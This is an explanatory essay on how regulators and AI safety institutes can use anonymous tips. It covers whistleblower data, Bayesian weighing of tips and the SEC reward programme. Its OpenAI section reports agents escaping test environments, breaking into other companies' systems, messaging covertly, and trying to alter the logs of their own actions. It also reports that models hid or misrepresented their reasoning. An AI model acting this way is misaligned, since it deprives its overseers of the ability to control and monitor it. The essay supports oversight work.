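# Anonymous tips as evidence for AI oversight bodies

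## Anonymous tips and the bodies that might use them

An anonymous tip is unproven information about possible wrongdoing or danger, sent to an authority by someone it cannot identify. Police forces, tax offices and financial regulators have long worked with such tips. In artificial intelligence, the natural recipients are oversight bodies, meaning the regulators, safety institutes and inspectorates that monitor AI developers. The natural senders are people who work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they know things the oversight bodies do not. But an unnamed sender might be a well-placed engineer, a former employee with a grudge, a competitor or someone repeating gossip, and the message may look much the same in each case.

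Suppose a frontier developer has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to evade human monitoring before the company's own staff start using it. An oversight body later receives an unsigned message through its website. The sender claims to work at the company and writes that research teams began using a new model to write and run code three weeks ago, and that nobody had run the promised test. The company has not released the model, and as far as anyone outside knows, nothing has gone wrong.

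### What outsiders can and cannot see

When a company sells access to a model, outsiders learn about it in ways the company does not control. Users report problems, and researchers, journalists and competitors examine the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders get no such information about a model used only internally. In the skipped-test case, an outsider could read very little beyond the promise.

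The law narrows this gap somewhat. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But neither law defines "extensively", and neither gives officials an independent way to check the summaries, which need not include the underlying test data. A company that had skipped a test could leave that out. Under the EU's rules, as Kwon and Casper read them, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of a company's safety processes while a model stays internal, because the detailed report on the model is due only when it goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find the widest gap in a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. A developer could run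 a powerful internal system for years in violation of that law, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or when the model was eventually released.

Companies could volunteer more information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts that outsiders would need, including how a developer has stress-tested its safeguards and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. Outsiders sometimes get direct access, as when a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. But the company has to invite them, and a company that had just broken a promise would have little reason to do so.

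The company would not have to disclose a skipped test either. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. A skipped test with no visible consequence involves none of these.

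### Why insiders often know first

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The case shows that a written warning existed well before outsiders had an incident to investigate, but not what an oversight body would have done with it, because the employees wrote to their own managers.

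Better data are available on corporate fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. A tip preceded detection in about 43% of them, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that 55% of the tips came from employees. Together, these figures suggest that employees' tips exposed a little under a quarter of the frauds. Tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method. The study can only include frauds that somebody detected, and the comparison with AI is loose. If anything, a skipped test should be harder to find without a tip, since it leaves no missing money for an auditor to trace.

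Insiders often report a problem within their organisation before going to an outside authority. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, at least 90% of whom worked for the organisation they reported. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. The sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded, so the exact shares may not hold for ordinary cases, but the shift from internal to outside reporting matches earlier research. By the time an oversight body receives an anonymous tip about a skipped test, the sender may already have complained to a manager, who can then probably guess who sent it.

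### Anonymous, confidential and public disclosure

In an anonymous report, the recipient does not know who sent it. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the sender's name but keeps it from others, including the sender's employer. In a public disclosure, the person makes the claim openly, usually under their name.

The main difference for the recipient is whether they can question the source. An official with a confidential source can check that the person works at the company, ask how they know that nobody ran the test, and go back to them once the company has given its version. An official with an anonymous message has only the text, unless the sender used a two-way mailbox, an online inbox that lets the recipient question a source who stays unnamed. An official can also question a source who goes public, but the disclosure warns the company at the same time.

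The same person can be confidential to one recipient and anonymous to another. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed people who described internal debates about models that the two companies had not released. Mills presumably knows who they are, but a regulator who reads the article does not and cannot question them. The research literature also blurs this distinction. Beri and Baker count four of their 30 whistleblowers (13%) as having sought anonymity. The four include the source of the Panama Papers, who concealed their own identity, and a man named Tamm, whose identity New York Times reporters protected. Two of the four later lost their anonymity. Beri and Baker suspect that 13% is too low for whistleblowers in general, because their sample came from lists of notable cases and a named person makes a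 better news story.

### Who receives a tip, and what it is good for

Regulators enforce particular laws and can usually demand answers about matters those laws cover. The European AI Office, for instance, can request documents from developers of general-purpose models. Safety institutes advise governments and test models, mostly with companies' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The US government's framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Inspectorates examine sites in person, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants, and what they can demand depends on the statute or treaty they work under. General law enforcers, such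 as the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department, can pursue an AI company when its conduct falls under laws that apply to everyone.

Any of these bodies can use a tip as a reason to investigate, as a guide to where to look, or as proof. The first use requires little trust in the tip. If one letter to the company might settle the matter, even a modest chance that the tip is right can justify writing the letter.

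Most of the value of anonymous tips probably lies in the second use. Kwon and Casper observe that several laws let regulators obtain detailed information on request, but this power helps only a regulator who already knows what to request and from whom. The sender of the skipped-test tip provides that knowledge by giving the company, the model, the test and the approximate week. An official who doubts the whole story can still ask for the records of that test for that model between two dates. A company would find it much harder to answer this request vaguely than a general question about safety practices, and the request works equally well whoever sent the tip.

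An unsigned statement is very weak proof, because the official cannot show that the sender was in a position to know and the company cannot question the sender. An attached document may be stronger proof if someone can show that it is genuine. More often, the official has to prove the claim with records or witnesses that the tip helped them find.

### From tip to finding

At intake, the oversight body records the message and, if it can, sets up a way to reply. Staff then triage the tip, deciding whether to drop it, keep it on file or investigate it. They consider how serious the claim would be if true, whether it is specific enough to check, and whether it falls within the body's remit.

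The skipped-test tip could fall outside a regulator's remit. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be clearly risky and still break no law. The regulator would need a legal basis for acting. It might cite the review that SB 53 requires before extensive internal use, or argue that the company's broken public promise was a deceptive claim about its safeguards. A safety institute is freer to consider the risk itself but has less power to act on it.

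If the tip passes triage, staff look for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not depend on the sender. They can do some of this without alerting the company, by comparing the message with the company's published commitments, its quarterly summaries and what former employees will tell them. Asking the company directly yields more evidence but puts the source at risk. If only six people knew that the test had not taken place, those six are the sender's anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent the tip. A careless detail in a letter to the company could reveal which of them sent it.

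If early checks support the tip, the body opens a formal inquiry. It puts the allegation to the company and, where it has the power, demands test logs and interviews staff. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as having run the test under another name, or the "new model" may have been a small update to one it had already tested. The body then finds that the claim was true, partly true or untrue, or that the evidence did not settle it.

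The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that investigators find at least partly true. It can be misleading, because a body can raise its rate by investigating only the tips that look most likely to be confirmed, and a body that cannot demand the logs will fail to substantiate many true claims.

### How far a tip should move the recipient

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on what a tip is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

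odds after the tip = odds before the tip × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much likelier the tip is if its claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers skip a promised test before 5% of internal launches. This base rate means that, before any tip arrives, the odds that a developer skipped the test are 1 to 19. Suppose also that someone sends a tip 30% of the time when the developer skipped the test, and 2% of the time, out of error or malice, when it did not. A tip then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 30 divided by 2, or 15. The odds become 15 to 19, a probability of about 44%.

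Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 internal launches, 50 involve a skipped test, and 15 of those lead to a tip. Of the other 950, 19 lead to a tip anyway. The body receives 34 tips, of which 15 are right. A tip is therefore a very good reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. More than half of these tips are false, and each false one takes somebody time to check.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. With a base rate of 1%, the same tip raises the probability only to about 13%. If false tips arrive 10% of the time instead of 2%, a tip raises the original 5% only to about 14%. The absence of a tip is weak evidence of compliance. It lowers the probability only from 5% to about 3.6%, because most skipped tests in this example never produce a tip.

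Letting people report anonymously could plausibly raise both reporting rates, by making honest employees less afraid and false accusers less accountable. If both rates doubled, the likelihood ratio would still be 15 and each tip would be as credible as before. But the body would learn of 30 of the 50 skipped tests instead of 15, and would receive 38 false tips instead of 19. Whether that is an improvement depends on how easily the body can tell true tips from false ones.

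A second tip of equal strength multiplies the odds by 15 again and raises the probability to about 92%, provided that the two tips are independent. They are independent if, once we know whether the company skipped the test, receiving one tip doesn't change the chance of receiving the other. Tips from two engineers who separately searched for the test results and found none would be nearly independent. If the second sender merely heard the story from the first, she might well have passed it on whether or not it was true. Her tip then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability stays at about 44%. If she heard the rumour and made one half-hearted attempt to check it, her tip might have a ratio of 2, which would raise the probability to about 61%.

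Independent sources may be hard to find in this industry, which Beri and Baker describe as relatively tight-knit. Colleagues at one company also share meetings and chat channels. The accounts of the two dozen people who spoke to Mills are strong evidence that the internal debates were taking place, but weaker evidence of how controllable the models are, since many of these people may have relied on the same few test results.

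Anonymity makes the problem worse, because the recipient may not know whether two messages came from two people or from one person writing twice. An official dealing with confidential sources can rule this out and ask each person how they know. If the sources are anonymous, the official has to look for details in the second message that nobody could have taken from the first. It is often better to seek the test log, which the rumour will not have affected, than to count messages.

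## OpenAI in 2026: undisclosed incidents and dismissed researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next ten weeks, the public learned of several more incidents involving OpenAI's models, some of which predated the Hugging Face attack. Enough dates are now public to ask who inside the company knew about each incident and whether a tip to an oversight body could have exposed it sooner.

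### Who made the incidents public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had entered its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found the break-in first and announced it five days earlier.

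Outside testers found two other incidents, according to a letter that 29 members of Congress sent to OpenAI on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The account here of two incidents involving government websites comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that cites reports in The New York Times. Koch and two co-authors wrote it as advocates who help AI whistleblowers.

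| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Use of accounts on four other services in the same attack | July | 28 July | OpenAI |
| Two unsanctioned actions during British government tests | Not stated | 4 August | AI Security Institute |
| Unauthorised internet access during a test by Irregular, an outside evaluator | Not stated | 4 August | OpenAI, after Irregular identified it |
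| Unauthorised messages and internet access by agents in training | From May | August | OpenAI |
| Takeover of a German programming wiki | May and June | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Incident at an Australian Medicare website | Not stated | 23 September | The New York Times |
| Incidents at US government websites | Not stated | 25 September | The New York Times |

OpenAI was the first to publish three of the eight incidents, and it found two of those while reviewing an attack that the victim had already announced. Koch quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as conceding that "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Merken and Scarcella note that Anthropic has also reported such incidents, in which some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

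### Would a tip have exposed them sooner?

A tip would have sped up disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in itself by a day at most, because OpenAI's staff linked the break-in to their agents on 20 July and the company said so publicly the next day.

The events before the break-in offered a much better opportunity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Casar (2026), the congressman who organised the August letter, adds that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let its evaluations continue both times. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board. The company has not said how many people did, but at least one team knew, and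 the staff who dealt with each of the two alerts knew part of what had happened.

The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 46 days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The June alert came 14 days before the break-in and the July alert six days before. An oversight body would have had to receive a tip, triage it and get an answer from the company before the break-in. Six weeks might be enough for a letter and a reply, but six days would be too short unless the body had an emergency procedure and staff who could recognise the danger in an unsigned message.

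A letter in early June could have helped because OpenAI's leaders lacked information their staff had. If a regulator had asked whether any model in training had reached the internet since April, someone senior would probably have had to find out.

It is less clear whether anyone would have sent the tip. OpenAI says that nobody had yet understood the wider implications of what the team saw, and people do not usually report what they think is a software fault. This explanation is plausible, though it also suits the company, since failing to understand a warning sounds better than ignoring it. If it is true, the people with the most specific knowledge had the least reason to write. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring, as The New York Times reported, had understood the general problem. A tip about missing monitoring therefore seems more likely than one about the message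 board. An official could have used it to ask which training and evaluation runs nobody was watching.

Such a tip might have informed a regulator but not the public. OpenAI probably had no duty under US law to disclose the events of May and June, because they had no known victim when staff first noticed them. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour of that kind.

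An early tip can also protect the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. They identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages. But when OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the affected server in July, they erased the earlier message board as a side effect. The agents had also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A regulator with a tip in June could have told the company to preserve its records. It would also have needed to ask for copies that the models could not alter, because a log is good corroboration only if the system under investigation could not have written it.

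The investigators' terms covered 26 June to 13 July, leaving out the weeks when the internal team had made its observations. Someone on that team could have told the investigators or a regulator that the period was too short. According to Casar, METR still lists as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

The German case is harder to judge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a programming wiki in May and June, which went unnoticed until late August. If OpenAI's own staff didn't notice them either, nobody could have sent a tip. Koch, however, cites Reuters' report on the wiki and accuses the company of keeping at least one incident quiet for weeks until outsiders found it. If that is right, a tip could have revealed the incident weeks earlier. Bonifacic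 (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* that OpenAI said it was investigating after the researchers published, which is consistent with staff having known about the edits or not.

A tip about the wiki would have been unusually easy to check, because the edits were on a public website. An official with the address could have confirmed within minutes, without alerting OpenAI, that something odd had happened there. Tracing the edits to OpenAI's agents would have taken longer. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cited both the outside research and two people familiar with the matter.

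Tips would probably have added least to the incidents that outside testers found. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests, held its own records and could publish what it saw. Irregular's staff may have been less free to publish, because OpenAI was their client. Employees of such contractors are a second group of possible sources for a regulator, with records that the developer does not control. The value of a tip about the government websites depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of those incidents, and Koch gives no date.

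In one case, OpenAI did not answer questions that were already quite specific. The members of Congress asked about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They also asked whether anyone had warned the company and how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits. OpenAI's reply on 31 August mostly referred them to published accounts. On 2 September, Casar complained that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the disconnections, and that a footnote in the reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June without saying how many cases there were. The researchers published their findings about the wiki on 4 September. A tip would have let the members ask about the wiki by name, but individual members cannot compel a company to answer a letter.

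### Precise tips and small groups

A detailed tip about the events of May would have been the most useful, but the details could have exposed its sender. Suppose that the internal team held a six-person meeting about the agent's internet access and decided not to tell senior management. (OpenAI has described no such meeting.) One of the six could write to a regulator that "OpenAI's models keep getting onto the internet". Hundreds of employees might have written that, but an official could do little with it, and the company could truthfully reply that it investigates all anomalies. If she instead named the training run, the decision and the date of the meeting, the official could ask for the minutes, but the company would know that the source was probably one of six people.

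The risk to the sender depends on both the size of the anonymity set and how strongly the employer suspects each person in it. If six people are equally suspect, each has about a 17% chance of being the source. If one of them had already complained to a manager, the company might think her five times as likely as any of the others to have written, which would raise her chance to 5 out of 10, or 50%. If she had sent the vague message, which 600 people could have written, the same history would put her chance at 5 out of 604, or less than 1%.

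Details that look harmless separately can identify someone in combination. Forty people may know about a training run and fifty about a server fault, but perhaps only four know about both. The sender may not realise this, since she does not know what her colleagues know, but her employer is better placed to work out who knew about both.

An oversight body can reduce the problem by keeping the tip's details to itself and making a broader request. In the example, it could ask the company to list every case since April in which a model in training reached the internet without permission. Anyone who knew about any of those cases might have prompted that request. The official can then check the answer against the tip. If the list includes the May event, the company has confirmed it and the official never has to mention the meeting. If the event is missing, either the tip was wrong or the list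 is incomplete, and finding out which may require a narrower question that puts the source at risk. The broad request also takes more work, because the company has to gather more records and officials have to read them.

This method fails when the sender tells the oversight body nothing specific either. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details. A regulator could have learned from the letter that well-placed people were worried, but not which model or document to ask about. The signatories seem to have understood this difficulty,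 since in the full text, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, they asked AI companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

They also had financial reasons for caution. A few weeks earlier, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned, often most of their wealth, if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Whistleblowers later complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

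Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded to the open letter partly by pointing out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". The operator of an internal hotline works for the employer, so a sender cannot give the operator precise details without also giving them to the company, which can look up who attended a meeting. The sender's anonymity therefore depends largely on who reads the messages. In a 2024 letter, the Office of Sen. Schatz asked OpenAI to whom its whistleblowing channels reported.

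### The dismissed researchers

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two days earlier, by Koch's account, OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". An official who received a tip that a company had broken it would therefore need another legal basis to demand records.

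Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust, argued that its work requires a high degree of trust, and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

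The researchers deny that they did anything outside their jobs, and set out their case in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, who had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. According to Koch, Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an IT error, and reported this within minutes.

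The public evidence does not settle who is right. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since an employee can break an information policy while doing what she believes is her job, especially if the company has not made clear what evaluators may see. OpenAI might be unable to explain itself fully without revealing the information it wants to protect, but outsiders have only its summary of the investigation file it holds. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, though not necessarily what OpenAI had authorised him to say.

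For an oversight body, the dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more than whether OpenAI was justified. The researchers said they feared that the company's handling of the matter had discouraged open disagreement about safety. There is no data yet on whether staff report less than before. Some may keep quiet, while others who would once have given their names may instead send anonymous tips, and a regulator would find it harder to question them. Few employees deal with outside evaluators, so they would easily come under suspicion if a regulator revealed that it knew something only they could have passed on.

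### What a reporter can do with unnamed employees

Insiders were still talking in late November, when Mills reported on the debates over unreleased models. The unnamed sources said Anthropic and OpenAI had found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or produced misleading versions of it. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

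Almost nothing in the article would help an employer identify a source. Mills attributes most claims to "sources" collectively and gives no date, test name or model name for the failures of control. Such general claims would be weak evidence in a single unsigned message. They are stronger in the article because a reporter gathered them from many people and could presumably confirm their identities. Publication also drew replies from both companies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, addresses what happened in any particular test.

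A regulator that received the same accounts would need the details Mills left out, including which tests the models had failed and who had seen the results. If it had the power, it could then demand the results themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation of such behaviour requires, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. A newspaper cannot compel any of this, and OpenAI granted METR only part of it.

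The article could also help a regulator protect its own source. A sudden request for the results of containment tests would normally suggest to a company that one of its employees had talked. After the article, a regulator could send the same request to both companies and cite the article as its reason. Neither company could then tell from the request alone whether the regulator had a source.

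## The SEC whistleblower program: 27,000 tips a year

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) encourages tips by paying for them through a whistleblower program that Congress set up in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a tip leads to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions, the person who sent it can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. According to the SEC, it had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people by the end of September 2023. The largest award was $279 million.

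A source can stay anonymous to the SEC throughout an investigation and still collect an award at the end. The rules also make it risky for such a source to lie.

### The form and the lawyer

Suppose the developer in the skipped-test case is a listed company whose annual report told investors that it always runs the promised test, and an engineer there knows this is untrue. She can report it on the SEC's Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral") online, by post or by fax. If she leaves out her name, the SEC will still review the tip. But according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024), an anonymous tipster cannot qualify for an award unless a lawyer represents her.

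Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), the engineer completes the form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who sends the SEC the information without her name. The lawyer must certify that he has verified her identity, has reviewed the signed form and believes it to be true, correct and complete. He must also have her binding consent to give the SEC the signed form if the SEC suspects her of knowingly lying, and he must deliver it within seven days of a request. When the SEC (2010) proposed these rules, it wrote that it had designed the perjury declaration and the lawyer's role to deter false submissions.

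The engineer is therefore an anonymous source to the SEC but a confidential one to her lawyer, who can question her and read any documents she has. The SEC learns that a named professional has checked her identity and is willing to vouch for the form. MoloLamken's *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?* explains that the SEC can also send her questions through the lawyer, so he does much the same job as a two-way mailbox. He can also warn her when an answer would reveal her identity.

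The lawyer probably filters out impostors and liars better than honest mistakes. He does not have to inspect the company's records, and if he knows little about machine learning, he may sincerely certify a tip that confuses one test with another. His fee may affect which tips get through more than his certification does. Whistleblowers' lawyers commonly work for a share of any award, so they earn nothing for their time if a claim wins no award. This gives them good reason to turn away weak tips, but also true ones that would lead to a small fine or none.

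Almost a quarter of award recipients had reported anonymously through a lawyer, according to the SEC's 2016 report to Congress, as cited by National Law Review. About half of all recipients had a lawyer when they first filed. These figures don't show whether anonymous tips filed through lawyers are more likely than average to earn an award, because that depends on what share of all tips they make up. If they were 5% of all tips, they were about five times as likely as the average tip to earn an award, but if they were 25%, they were no more likely. Even a large difference might arise because people with strong evidence are more likely to hire a lawyer.

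### Triage and investigation

The SEC's online portal gives each tip a number, which the sender can quote when adding information later. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), staff in the Enforcement Division's Office of Market Intelligence then examine every tip. They assign each promising tip to one of the SEC's eleven regional offices, a specialist unit or a team at headquarters. If a tip concerns an existing investigation, they forward it to the people working on that case.

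Staff are more likely to pass on a tip that is specific, credible and timely. It helps if the sender names the people involved, gives examples of particular transactions or points to internal documents. The engineer would have a better chance if she gave the launch date, the name of the person who approved it and the test log's location than if she wrote that her company was reckless. As in the OpenAI example, these details could also identify her.

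A tip can be valuable even if the SEC already has a case open. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved staff a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions, identifying key witnesses and documents, and helping draft subpoenas and targeted requests. The whistleblower received no money because the SEC had collected none by the time of the final order. In another case, joint whistleblowers met staff many times and shared an award of about $12 million. Giving more help can raise an award, which puts anonymous sources at some disadvantage because they would have to give all their help through a lawyer.

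If the engineer complains to her employer first and writes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as having arrived on the day she complained internally. Using the company's own channels may also increase her award. But since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, Dodd-Frank has protected employees from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC before the employer retaliated, and the SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) require that report to be in writing. An employee who complains to a manager and waits therefore risks retaliation without Dodd-Frank's protection. Writing to the SEC first is safer and gives the SEC a chance to act before the company knows that anyone has noticed a problem.

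The engineer may hear nothing for years. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential and generally will not say whether it has opened one.

### When the source must give a name

If the SEC wins more than $1 million in sanctions, it publishes a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. The engineer must put her name on the claim form, and the SEC must verify her identity before it pays her, because some people cannot receive awards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Eligibility and forms* bars several groups, including SEC employees and their close relatives, members of law enforcement organisations, and anyone with a criminal conviction related to the case.

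SEC staff evaluate claims only after all appeals in the case have ended. If the engineer is still anonymous by then, the SEC has won without knowing who she was, so it must have proved its case with records and other witnesses.

The engineer may not stay anonymous. MoloLamken warns that officials may work out who a source is from the information itself, or may need the source to testify. The SEC may also have to disclose a whistleblower's identity to a defendant in court, and the confidentiality rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets it share identifying information with prosecutors and other regulators. If her lawyer has kept her name from the SEC, then defendants, prosecutors and other regulators won't have it either, unless they can infer it.

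### Two people, 26,000 tips

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers* reports that the same two sent over 14,000 of about 24,980 tips the year before. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* gives comparable figures for 2023.

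| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The total number of tips was a misleading guide to whether more insiders were coming forward. It rose by almost 40% between 2023 and 2024, but nearly all of the increase came from two people. Between 2024 and 2025 it rose by only 8%, which largely hid a surge of about 36% in tips from everyone else. The SEC's figures are rounded, so the true increase in tips from everyone else might be nearer 30% or 45%.

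Carlton Fields doubts that the two people's tips are useful. Together they sent 14,000 a year, an average of 19 a day each, and nobody could have first-hand knowledge of that many violations. Spending ten minutes on each of the 12,000 tips from 2025 would take staff 2,000 hours, about one employee's working year. They can probably deal with a familiar sender much faster, but staff reading an anonymous inbox might not recognise the sender, especially one who used a language model to vary the messages.

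Only anonymous sources who want an award need a lawyer, so the requirement does not stop people who give their names or don't want money from sending as many tips as they like.

The SEC bans some people from the program, but the bans apply to award claims. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case in question. It can also bar people who knowingly lie to it, but it can impose that bar only when considering an award application. After a bar, the SEC's whistleblower office will not act on that person's other applications, but the rule does not stop them from sending more tips. The SEC's published answers refer at one point to a bar for "three or more frivolous tips", but the rule and a later answer make clear that this means applications.

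The SEC barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. In one order, it barred a claimant who had filed hundreds of applications and repeatedly withdrawn and resubmitted them. A bar might discourage people who send tips in bulk hoping that one will match a successful case, because they could no longer collect an award. It would not affect someone who never claims one.

Even without the two people's tips, the SEC receives far more than it can pursue. The SEC (2026) counted 235 new standalone enforcement actions in its results for fiscal 2026. If each had begun with a different tip, there would still be fewer than one action for every 60 tips that everyone else sent the year before. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* reports that the SEC also lost about 15% of its employees between October 2024 and May 2025, leaving about 4,200. Triage is therefore mostly ranking, and the SEC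 will not pursue some tips that are probably true.

### What the award figures measure

The SEC awarded over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from over $255 million to 47 people in 2024. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the total rose to over $158 million in 2026, across 65 awards.

These totals are a poor measure of how good recent tips were. A few large cases can account for a large share of a year's total, and about $98 million of the 2024 money went to two people. Awards also come long after the tips that earned them, because the SEC must first finish the case. Results over a few months are even less informative. The SEC denied all 24 claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, and then ended the year with more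 awards than in 2025.

Accurate tips can go unrewarded, so the ratio of 48 recipients to 27,000 tips also does not show that nearly all tips are worthless. The sender of an accurate tip gets nothing if the SEC lacks the staff to pursue it, if the sanctions come to less than $1 million, or if the sender never makes a claim. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people. Its usual reasons for denial include that the information was not original or that investigators had not used it, and either can be true of an accurate tip.

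The share of tips that pass triage would be more useful, and the US Justice Department has published one such figure for a smaller reward program. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* reports that the department's Criminal Division received over 300 tips in the four months after it expanded the program in 2025, and found that almost 40% merited further investigation. Those investigations had not yet reached a result, so the figure is not a substantiation rate, and the department was judging its own program. But the figure suggests that a regulator can offer money without most of the tips being plainly useless, at least while the numbers are small.

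### Do tips improve enforcement?

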